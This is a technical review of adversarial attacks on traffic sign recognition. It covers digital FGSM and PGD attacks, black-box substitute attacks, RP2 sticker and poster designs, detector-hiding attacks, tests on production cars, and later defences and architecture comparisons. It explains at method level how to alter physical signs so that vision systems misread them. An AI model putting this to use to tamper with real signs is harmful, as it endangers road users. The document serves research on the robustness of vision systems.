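Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a small convolutional network on all 47 sign types in LISA and attacked it with FGSM and PGD. The network takes colour images of 128 by 128 pixels and has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and then two dense layers. It is one stage deeper than a LeNet. PGD took ten steps of 0.02. The table gives the percentage of test signs that the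 network classified correctly.

| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.93 | 84.93 |
| 0.05 | not tested | 12.40 |
| 0.10 | 17.26 | 5.19 |
| 0.15 | not tested | 4.46 |
| 0.20 | 11.26 | 4.21 |
| 0.30 | 9.48 | 4.21 |
| 0.40 | 8.83 | not tested |
| 0.50 | 7.86 | not tested |
| 0.60 | 7.29 | not tested |

As expected, PGD did more damage than FGSM at every perturbation budget tested with both. Its results at budgets of 0.20 and 0.30 are identical, probably because ten steps of 0.02 without a random start add up to at most 0.20.

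Tadessa and colleagues normalised the images with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which stretches the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. It is unclear whether they applied the attacks to the normalised values. If they did, an ε of 0.05 is only 0.025 on the usual scale, or about six grey levels out of 255.

The LeNet-5 that Yadav's group attacked with PGD classified 11.6% of digits correctly at ε = 0.157. The sign network fell to about the same accuracy at a third of that budget, or a sixth if the pixel scale ran from −1 to 1. A sign image of this size has 49,152 input values, 63 times as many as a digit image, so the square-root rule would predict a budget about eight times smaller. Image size alone could therefore explain the gap, but the sign network also started from a much lower accuracy and had 47 classes instead of ten.

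### Attacking a German sign classifier through a substitute

FGSM and PGD need the network's weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how an attacker can manage without them if the target returns a label for any image submitted. The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute network:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images and ask the target to label them.
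2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each image x, compute how the substitute's output for the target's label changes with each pixel, and create a new image x + λ · sign(∂F_label/∂x), with λ = 0.1.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set and train the substitute again.
5. After several rounds, attack the substitute with FGSM and submit the altered images to the target.

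Step 3 moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's labels there reveal more about its decision boundaries. When the group made new images by adding random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The set doubles in each round, so six rounds turn 1,000 images into 64,000. The group also described a sampling method that reduces this number.

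The attack targeted a GTSRB classifier that was loosely a LeNet, with two convolutional layers of 64 and 128 filters and two hidden layers of 256 units. It took colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The three substitutes also had two convolutional layers each, and the attack built their training sets from 500 or 1,000 GTSRB test images. They classified signs poorly, with accuracies of 60.12% for one and 71.42% for the other two.

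At ε = 0.3, FGSM made the substitutes misclassify more than 98.98% of the signs. This is an ordinary white-box result, similar to the LISA network's 90.5% error rate at the same nominal ε. The target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs. Both sets of figures include signs that the networks would have misclassified without any attack, which for the substitutes is about 30% to 40% of signs. The group had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, so if ε applies to the rescaled values, the change was smaller than 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1.

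The least accurate substitute produced altered signs that fooled the target about as often as those from the other substitutes, or more often. An attacker therefore needs only a substitute whose gradients point in similar directions to the target's, even if it copies the target poorly. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2023 survey, lists this as the first black-box attack on a sign classifier.

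Papernot and colleagues also used this method on digits, against a classifier they trained through the online service MetaMind, which kept the architecture and weights secret. The classifier misclassified 84.24% of the digits they altered at ε = 0.3. When they trained the substitute starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad instead of MNIST images, the rate was 78.72%. Below ε = 0.3, altered signs transferred better than altered digits, which the group attributed to the signs' larger number of input values.

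An attacker can also use a substitute model to get past a defence that only hides gradients. The group trained a classifier on FGSM images at ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. The classifier misread 10.12% of images altered using its own gradients but 38.54% of those altered using a substitute's. After training at ε = 0.3, the two error rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the protection from training with larger perturbations did not depend on hiding gradients.

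### Designing stickers for many views

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered the physical sign instead of the image file in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), still requires the classifier's weights, but the attacker changes only the sign's surface.

The researchers built two classifiers to test the attack. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one dense layer. They trained it on the 17 most common LISA signs, and it classified 91% of the test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is a public implementation of Sermanet and LeCun's multi-scale network, with 95.7% accuracy. Because the researchers had no German stop signs to photograph, they replaced those in GTSRB with American ones from LISA. Both networks take crops of 32 by 32 pixels.

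*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that LISA-CNN reached 98.69% accuracy on validation images after training on the 16 sign types with the best images. This result is not directly comparable to the 91% figure because the selection left out very blurry images.

RP2 looks for the change δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(M · δ) + average over views xᵢ of J( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), y* )

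J is the loss for the wrong class y* that the attacker wants, such as a 45 mph speed limit. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, one term keeps the change small, another pushes the classifier toward y*, and λ sets the balance between them.

The average over views is meant to keep the attack working as the camera moves. The views xᵢ are photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, plus copies that the group cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. Tᵢ turns and scales the change to match each photograph, so that the stickers appear where they would on the real sign. Suppose one design gives a loss of 0.1 on one photograph and 5 on nine others, while another gives 0.8 on all ten. The average losses are 4.51 and 0.8, so RP2 selects the second design, which works moderately well on every photograph.

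The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that permits changes only inside the sticker shapes. To position it, the group first let the attack alter the whole sign while penalising the L1 norm of the change, which tends to concentrate the alterations in a few places. They then put a graffiti-shaped mask over those places and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty.

NPS, the non-printability score, discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour p̂ in the design, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, and then adds up these products:

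NPS = Σ_p̂ Π_p |p̂ − p|

If a printer could produce only the grey values 0, 0.5 and 1, a sticker with the value 0.5 would have a penalty of 0, because it matches one of the printable values. A value of 0.75 would have a penalty of 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.05, which is the product of its distances from the three printable values. Minimizing the penalty therefore moves each colour toward one that the printer can match.

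### Laboratory and drive-by results

In the laboratory test, the group photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had correctly labeled the unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car and drove toward the sign on a straight track at up to 20 mph, filming from about 250 feet away until they passed it. They classified every tenth frame. All the attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed to make the classifier output a specific wrong label.

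| Network | Alteration | Intended wrong answer | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | poster over a stop sign | speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | poster over a right-turn sign | stop | 11 of 15 | not tested |
| LISA-CNN | graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| LISA-CNN | black and white stickers on a stop sign | speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
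| GTSRB-CNN | black and white stickers on a stop sign | speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN still misclassified the four right-turn photographs that it did not assign to the intended class. The graffiti-like stickers failed only at close range, four times at 5 feet and once at 10 feet. Every attack on a stop sign succeeded at distances of 20 feet or more.

The samples are small. A drive-by rate of 84.8% implies at least 33 frames (28 of 33), but consecutive frames of one sign resemble each other. The 15 laboratory photographs also show a single sign with one set of stickers. Even if these were independent trials, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate of about 82%. The experiments show that a particular design can work from many viewpoints, but not how often RP2 would produce such a design for a new sign.

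Other researchers have reproduced the main result. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) describes new photographs of signs with black and white stickers. LISA-CNN misclassified all of these photographs, 95.56% of them as the class the attack intended. It correctly classified all the unaltered signs in the same collection.

Simpler stickers than RP2's may also fool LISA-CNN. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that one plain black or white sticker in the right place can make it misclassify a sign, with up to 90% confidence in the wrong answer. For one or two stickers, the search also found positions that worked on every sign tested. The tests added the stickers digitally to Street View images, so they did not show whether printed stickers would work when photographed. The results still suggest that part of RP2's success comes from the classifier's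 poor handling of partly covered signs. Testing stickers of the same size in random positions would help measure how large that part is.

### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical attacks would fail against a moving car. An altered sign might fool the network from one distance, but the pixel pattern changes as the car approaches. If the network reads the sign correctly in most frames, a majority vote over the frames gives the right answer.

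They photographed stop signs, altered the images, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The attacks used 100 original images and targeted YOLO, a network that finds objects in a scene. The table gives the percentage of prints in which YOLO detected the stop sign.

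| Print | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| BIM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

BIM cut the detection rate by more than half at 0.5 metres but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at the longer distance, so there were few detections left for the attacks to prevent. A larger print or a better camera would have made the comparison more informative.

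The group also altered 30 signs to fool a separate sign classifier. They scored these prints with YOLO too, so the results do not show whether the prints still fooled the classifier. Contrary to the argument about distance, YOLO detected the FGSM prints 70% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres, probably because these alterations were coarser and easier to see from further away.

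In a road test, Lu and colleagues attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera recording two frames a second. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest of the sequence. This supports their conclusion for the attacks they used, none of which accounted for changing viewpoints. They asked whether anyone could make an alteration that worked from most viewpoints.

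OpenAI responded with an image of a cat that a classifier misread at several scales. The classifier misread a second cat image at several scales and orientations, but that image was visibly distorted. Eykholt's stickers fooled classifiers on real signs at distances of up to 40 feet, but this was shown only for classifiers that received a neatly cropped image of the sign.

### Finding a sign before classifying it

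A classifier labels an image that consists mostly of one sign, while a detector must find the sign in a whole street scene before labeling it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that only attacks on detectors threaten cars, because a car's camera does not supply cropped signs.

Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, detected the altered stop signs in Eykholt's images and videos about as well as ordinary ones. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels together, while Faster R-CNN proposes boxes first and then classifies their contents.

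Their explanation was that cropping closely around a sign and resizing the result to 32 by 32 pixels removes much of the effect of distance and slant, so the stickers' appearance varies less than it would in a full scene. A detector's boxes are less precise, which shifts the stickers within the box, and its predictions can also depend on the sign's surroundings.

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped their images by hand. When they cropped them semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the black and white stickers produced the intended answer in 70% of cases instead of 100% on LISA-CNN, and in 60% instead of 80% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave a wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Careful cropping therefore helped the attacker choose the error, but the stickers could cause errors without it.

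Within a few months, both sides had fooled detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented altered images and physical objects that fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though they needed large changes. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt's group announced posters and stickers that fooled YOLO, and it published the full experiments the next year.

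Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, agreed that the original RP2 did not model enough variation for a detector. They added computer-generated changes in perspective, position and size. They also replaced the loss, because YOLO v2 predicts five boxes for each of 361 grid cells and a single confident box is enough to detect the sign. The new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of the 1,805 boxes, which the attack tried to lower below the detection threshold. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector failed to find the stop sign.

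| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | poster designed for YOLO v2 | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The attack worked up to about 30 feet away. Outdoors, the transferred poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than half of the frames, so a majority vote across frames could still have found it. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack designed for Faster R-CNN that altered stop signs in ways a person would probably notice. Lu's group was therefore right that the 2017 stickers did not fool standard detectors, but the stickers failed because of their design, not because detectors are generally immune.

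### Tests on production cars

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises the more practical objection that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down with far less effort, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. One possible advantage of stickers is that passers-by could mistake them for graffiti and leave them in place. Whether stickers would affect a car on the road depends on how its sign recognition works, which manufacturers keep secret.

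*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on the roof of a car park. They used three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the detector version of RP2. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed the stickers on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

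Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, making five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two source networks brought the total to 30 combinations. The group tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. One success was RP2 with stickers designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was a 2019 attack with stickers designed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate of 6.67% was far below the 51.6% average that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

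Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The consistent failure across 28 combinations is much stronger evidence. The group estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every vehicle sold by five brands, although the group tested only one model from each of four of them.

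Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, its overall chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 50% per moment, it is only 3%. The memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because one recognition is enough. With a 50% chance at each of the five moments, such an attack succeeds 97% of the time.

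The group applied this reasoning to white-box attacks on research detectors. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. Much of the drop comes from its weak results at 5 to 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames. The strongest of the three attacks hid the sign in 87.1% of frames, and its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 45.1%.

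Memory does not explain the results on the cars very well. Only two of the cars recognised stop signs. Two attacks succeeded against the one that remembered the signs, while all six combinations tried on the one without this memory failed. Poor transfer from the research detectors to the cars' own networks is at least as plausible an explanation, and the group presents memory only as one possible factor.

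These tests also don't show how a production car would respond to stickers that change a sign's label, as Eykholt's did on LISA-CNN. Wang and colleagues point out that this would depend on whether a new reading replaces the one in memory. If the car keeps its first reading, the stickers must work at the greatest distance from which it can recognise the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the display might alternate between a stop sign and the false speed limit. Eykholt's graffiti-like stickers, which failed mostly at 5 feet, could then mislead the car on the approach and stop working just before it reached the sign.

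## Early and later sign classifiers compared

The best-known sticker attacks fooled LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN on mostly German ones. Each network was trained on only one image set, so these results cannot show whether the weakness came from the architecture or the training data. Some researchers still test only one network trained on one dataset. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* used only LISA-CNN because it is the most common target, on the assumption that the ideas would apply equally to other networks.

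In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight networks on both image sets and attacked them all with the same method. They concluded that the established sign networks are much easier to fool than general-purpose ones.

### Eight networks on two sets of signs

The three established networks are LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN. CNN-STN contains a spatial transformer, a module that learns to rotate, shift and rescale the sign before later layers classify it. The other five are general image classifiers from 2015 to 2019. The comparison excludes larger networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to keep the networks similar in size.

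| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on LISA | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 0.74 million | 99.71% | 98.13% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 16.6 million | 99.78% | 98.91% |
| CNN-STN | 0.86 million | 99.85% | 99.43% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 99.85% | 99.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 99.71% | 98.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 99.63% | 98.09% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 million | 99.27% | 96.06% |
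| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 99.34% | 98.73% |

The LISA version had 6,834 images in 16 classes, with a fifth held out for testing. The best networks misclassified two of the test images and the worst misclassified ten. The differences between networks are clearer on GTSRB. CNN-STN has fewer than a million parameters but matched or beat every newer design on both datasets. Some of the newer networks might have done better with other settings, because the researchers trained all eight networks with the same learning rate, which was ten times the usual default for their optimiser.

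### Altering a sign in two stages

Like Eykholt's sticker method, the attack by Pavlitska's group first finds the most vulnerable parts of the sign and then alters only those. The mask contains every pixel that the first stage changed by more than a threshold. The second stage starts again from the original image. To make the designs work from different views, the group used only computer-generated variation, whereas Eykholt's method also used photographs of real signs.

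The group compared an "inconspicuous" version of the attack with a "visible" one. They differ mainly in a colour penalty:

L_colour = Σ (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)², summed over the three pairs of colour channels

Nᵢ is the change to channel i. Adding 0.4 equally to red, green and blue gives a penalty of zero, while adding 0.4 to red alone gives a penalty of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The inconspicuous attack applies this penalty in both stages, which favours marks that look like dirt or graffiti. The visible attack drops the penalty in the second stage and halves the mask threshold.

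Neither version of the attack penalises the size of the change in the second stage, and the size of the mask varies between networks. The eight networks therefore faced the same procedure and data but not the same perturbation budget. The visible attack covered LISA-CNN's stop sign in bright colours but barely altered CNN-STN's. If the researchers had measured the smallest change that worked, CNN-STN might have looked like the weaker of the two.

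### Six of the eight networks misread an altered stop sign

For the digital tests, the group altered a stop sign and a speed limit 30 sign for each network. They reported the predicted class and the network's confidence in it, not a success rate over many signs. The next table shows the results for the networks trained on LISA when the inconspicuous attack tried to make them classify the stop sign as "speed limit 45".

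| Network | Confidence, unaltered sign | Read the altered sign as 45? | Confidence, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 78% | yes | 95% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 93% | yes | 80% |
| CNN-STN | 91% | yes | 89% |
| ResNet18 | 90% | yes | 31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78% | yes | 35% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88% | yes | 47% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87% | no | 86% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 90% | no | 90% |

The attack fooled all three established networks and three of the five general ones. If the six failures were distributed at random among the eight networks, all three established ones would fail 36% of the time (10 of 28 combinations). The result for this sign is therefore weak evidence that the two groups differ.

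The networks differ more clearly in confidence. A system that ignored answers below 50% confidence would have rejected the three general networks' errors but none of the established networks'. It would not have stopped the visible attack, under which ResNet18 read the sign as 45 with 89% confidence and DenseNet-121 did so with 90%. The training labels set a target of about 91% confidence in the right answer, so both networks were about as confident as they had learned to be on ordinary signs.

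MobileNetV2's resistance is suspicious because its confidence hardly moved, from 87.4% on the unaltered stop sign to 86.4% and 86.9% under the two attacks. An attack with no limit on the strength of the change should have had more effect. Perhaps few pixels passed the threshold in the first stage, leaving the second stage little to alter. Something similar may have happened with the GTSRB-CNN trained on German signs. Its confidence on the speed limit 30 sign was 90.89% both before and after the inconspicuous attack, so either the mask was empty or one of the two figures is a copying error.

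Networks trained on GTSRB also struggled with the unaltered pictures. GTSRB-CNN had only 8% confidence in its answer for the stop sign, despite its 98.91% test accuracy, so the picture was probably unlike the training images. Under the visible attack, all five general networks had at least 93% confidence in their answers for this sign, and MobileNetV2's confidence had risen from 37%. The attack works only by raising the probability of its chosen wrong class, so these increases suggest that it succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that attacks on the established GTSRB networks could not be reproduced on the general ones.

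### Printed signs and the effect of training data

For a physical test, Pavlitska and colleagues printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each network classified the signs as the attacker intended.

| Network | Trained on | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
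| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

LISA-CNN's reputation as an easy target seems to come largely from its usual training data. When the same architecture was trained on German images, the inconspicuous attack almost never worked. GTSRB-CNN also became much harder to fool when trained on GTSRB. The group suspects that LISA's smaller size is responsible. The number of classes may also matter, since a targeted attack on a GTSRB network has to make one class outscore 42 others instead of 15. Training LISA-CNN on a subset of GTSRB with 16 classes and about 6,800 images would help separate the two explanations.

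Because the attacks were targeted, a low success rate does not mean that the network recognised the stop sign. The group notes that an attack could have a success rate of 0% against a network whose accuracy is also 0%.

CNN-STN does not fit the pattern. The visible attack always failed on the version trained on LISA and always succeeded on the one trained on GTSRB. The altered LISA signs looked almost like ordinary ones, so printing and photographing them may have removed the changes. The paper's text reports three successes out of four for CNN-STN, but its table shows only one. Each result comes from a single printed design, and another design for the same network could have given a very different result.

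The physical trial included no general-purpose networks, so it cannot support the paper's conclusion that the established networks were more vulnerable in the physical experiments as well as the digital ones.

### Three general networks under equal budgets

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tested AlexNet (2012), VGG16 (2014) and EfficientNet-B0 (2019) against FGSM and PGD with stated budgets, which makes the networks easier to compare. The tests used half of the GTSRB test images and ArTS, a set of Arabic traffic signs. PGD took ten steps of ε/5 from a random starting point. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

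| Attack | AlexNet | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, none | 94.28 | 97.34 | 98.16 |
| GTSRB, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 92.95 | 96.50 | 97.32 |
| GTSRB, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 46.90 | 56.77 | 55.47 |
| GTSRB, PGD, ε = 0.05 | 41.62 | 51.29 | 51.12 |
| ArTS, none | 98.55 | 99.56 | 99.39 |
| ArTS, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 82.11 | 90.24 | 92.14 |
| ArTS, PGD, ε = 0.05 | 77.86 | 89.40 | 92.21 |

The images, attack settings and nominal budget were the same for all three networks. AlexNet, the oldest, had the lowest accuracy under every attack. EfficientNet-B0 is five years newer than VGG16 but had no consistent advantage over it. It did no better under PGD on German signs and led by two to three percentage points on Arabic signs.

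The attacks were probably weak. Under PGD at about the same budget, an undefended network of the kind Mądry's group trained had only 3.5% accuracy on photographs, while these three classifiers kept about half of their accuracy on GTSRB. On Arabic signs, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose slightly when the budget grew from 0.03 to 0.05. A larger budget includes every change the smaller one allows, so PGD must have missed some adversarial examples. The accuracies are therefore upper limits, and a stronger attack could change the ranking.

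Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the three networks would be safer together. Their best method adds up the probabilities that the networks give to each class, with a weight for each network:

score(class) = w₁p₁(class) + w₂p₂(class) + w₃p₃(class)

Each misreading gets a penalty of 10 if it could cause a serious accident, 1 if its effects are minor and 0 if it is harmless. A network's weight is inversely proportional to its average penalty. In one test the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNet-B0. Suppose a sign shows a speed limit of 30, and these networks give 30 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, with the rest going to a speed limit of 80. With equal weights the system would output 80, but with these weights 30 scores 0.59 and the system outputs the correct limit.

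Under PGD at ε = 0.03, weighted voting raised accuracy on GTSRB to 62.20%, which is 15 points above AlexNet, the paper's main comparison, but only about five above VGG16, the best single network. Voting reduced dangerous errors by a larger margin. The ensemble made 48 of the most serious errors, compared with 118 for EfficientNet-B0 and 539 for AlexNet.

The study doesn't specify which network's gradients produced the images given to the voting system. An attacker who knew all three networks could attack their combined score directly, as Goodfellow's group did successfully with an average of twelve digit networks.

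### Patches around the edge of a sign

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, tested GTSRB-CNN alongside newer networks on Chinese signs. Their attack alters a narrow ring around the sign's edge and leaves the number or symbol uncovered. A segmentation model finds the outline, and a second network draws a patch to fit it. The second network is trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct class, averaged over small rotations and changes in size, brightness and contrast. Training also penalises colours and textures that stand out from the sign. The ring was 4% of the image's width for every classifier and usually covered less than a tenth of the pixels.

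The test set contained 265 signs, five from each of 53 classes. The classifiers had labeled all of the signs correctly before the attack, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack. The last column of the table covers printed signs with patches designed for GTSRB-CNN.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Highest success rate, digital | Success rate, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 98.39% | 84.09% | 78.3% |
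| ResNet18 | 99.40% | 89.23% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 98.09% | 80.08% | 51.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 96.84% | 91.95% | 43.3% |

(The paper's text swaps the digital figures for ResNet18 and MobileNetV3.)

The digital column gives one of the few direct comparisons of an early sign network with later ones using the same data, attack and altered area. GTSRB-CNN was harder to fool than ResNet18 and MobileNetV3, and slightly easier than ResNet50. This does not fit the idea that established sign networks are generally more vulnerable. But the differences are modest, and each figure is the highest from 100 rounds of training the attack. Success rates were still rising for ResNet50 and MobileNetV3, so with more training ResNet50 could have become easier to fool than GTSRB-CNN.

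The attacker had GTSRB-CNN's weights but relied on transfer for the other three networks, so the results from printed signs can't be used to rank the four. Ji and colleagues photographed the A4 prints from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, straight on and at 15 degrees to either side. Attacks on GTSRB-CNN succeeded about as often at each angle but less often from farther away, perhaps because the prints were much smaller than real signs.

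Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. Patches designed on ResNet18, ResNet50 or MobileNetV3 often fooled the other two networks but rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN. The group suggests that the older network's different architecture explains this. If so, an attacker who has only modern networks to practise on may find an older one harder to fool, even though it is no more robust to an attacker who has its weights.

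### Shadows, light and transformers

A shadow on a road sign is less likely to arouse suspicion than a sticker. Zhong and colleagues introduced the shadow attack in 2022. It darkens a polygon on the sign, using a colour system that separates lightness from hue so that a red area becomes darker red instead of grey. The attacker searches for a polygon that causes an error by trying different positions and checking the classifier's output, without using gradients. In Ji's experiments on ResNet18, a shadow attack succeeded about as often as the edge patches but changed pixels by an average of 19 grey levels, compared with 6 for the patches.

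In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé compared two ResNets with two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, using attacks with shadows, simulated light such as headlights and reflections, and RP2 patches. They designed the attacks on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and showed the same altered images to all four newer networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ordinary training.

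| Images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, unaltered | 96.0 | 96.1 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| GTSRB, shadow | 61.4 | 56.7 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| GTSRB, light | 75.8 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| GTSRB, RP2 | 50.4 | 55.3 | 66.9 | 58.9 |
| LISA, unaltered | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| LISA, shadow | 61.6 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
| LISA, light | 48.4 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| LISA, RP2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 43.6 |

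Using identical images keeps the attack budget the same for all four networks, but it tests only how well attacks transfer from the old networks to the new. An attacker with a transformer's weights could do much more damage. The study also gives no accuracies for GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, so readers cannot tell whether the newer networks improve on them.

The transformers did better than the ResNets on German signs under shadow and RP2 attacks, but not under light attacks. They had no such lead on American signs, where ViT-B/16 had the lowest accuracy of the four models under RP2. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* cites a 2021 comparison that found transformers no more robust than convolutional networks when both had the same training, and a 2022 study that found a similar result for ordinary training.

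Training may also explain part of the transformers' lead on GTSRB. ResNet-18 classified only 96.0% of the unaltered signs correctly here, compared with 99.18% in Pavlitska's study. MohajerAnsari and colleagues then trained all four networks with their own method, LAMDA, which uses no attacked images. A vision-language model first describes each type of sign in words, such as "a white sign with a red border and the number 50". Training then moves the features of each image closer to the description of its class, and trains the network to recognise which class names have similar meanings. LAMDA raised accuracy under shadows to 73.9% for ResNet-18 and 74.4% for Swin-T, cutting the gap between them from 9.7 points to 0.5. ResNet-34 also improved but stayed well behind, at 65.9%.

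The accuracies on unaltered signs cast some doubt on these gains. With LAMDA, all four networks reached 99.99% on GTSRB, while the top entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard has 99.71%. The researchers may have used an easier split of the data, or the training images may have included near-copies of the test signs.

Training every network with the same settings can still favour one architecture over another. Label smoothing, one of nine other defences in the study, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed GTSRB images by 3.7 points and ViT-B/16's by 18.7. Pavlitska's group had trained all eight of its networks with label smoothing.

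MohajerAnsari's group also attached two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a real speed limit 35 sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Testing four networks at each distance gave 16 readings for each training method. The ordinarily trained networks got six of the 16 right, and those trained with LAMDA got 12. All the readings come from one sign with one patch design, and the group left attacks computed on the newer networks themselves to future work.
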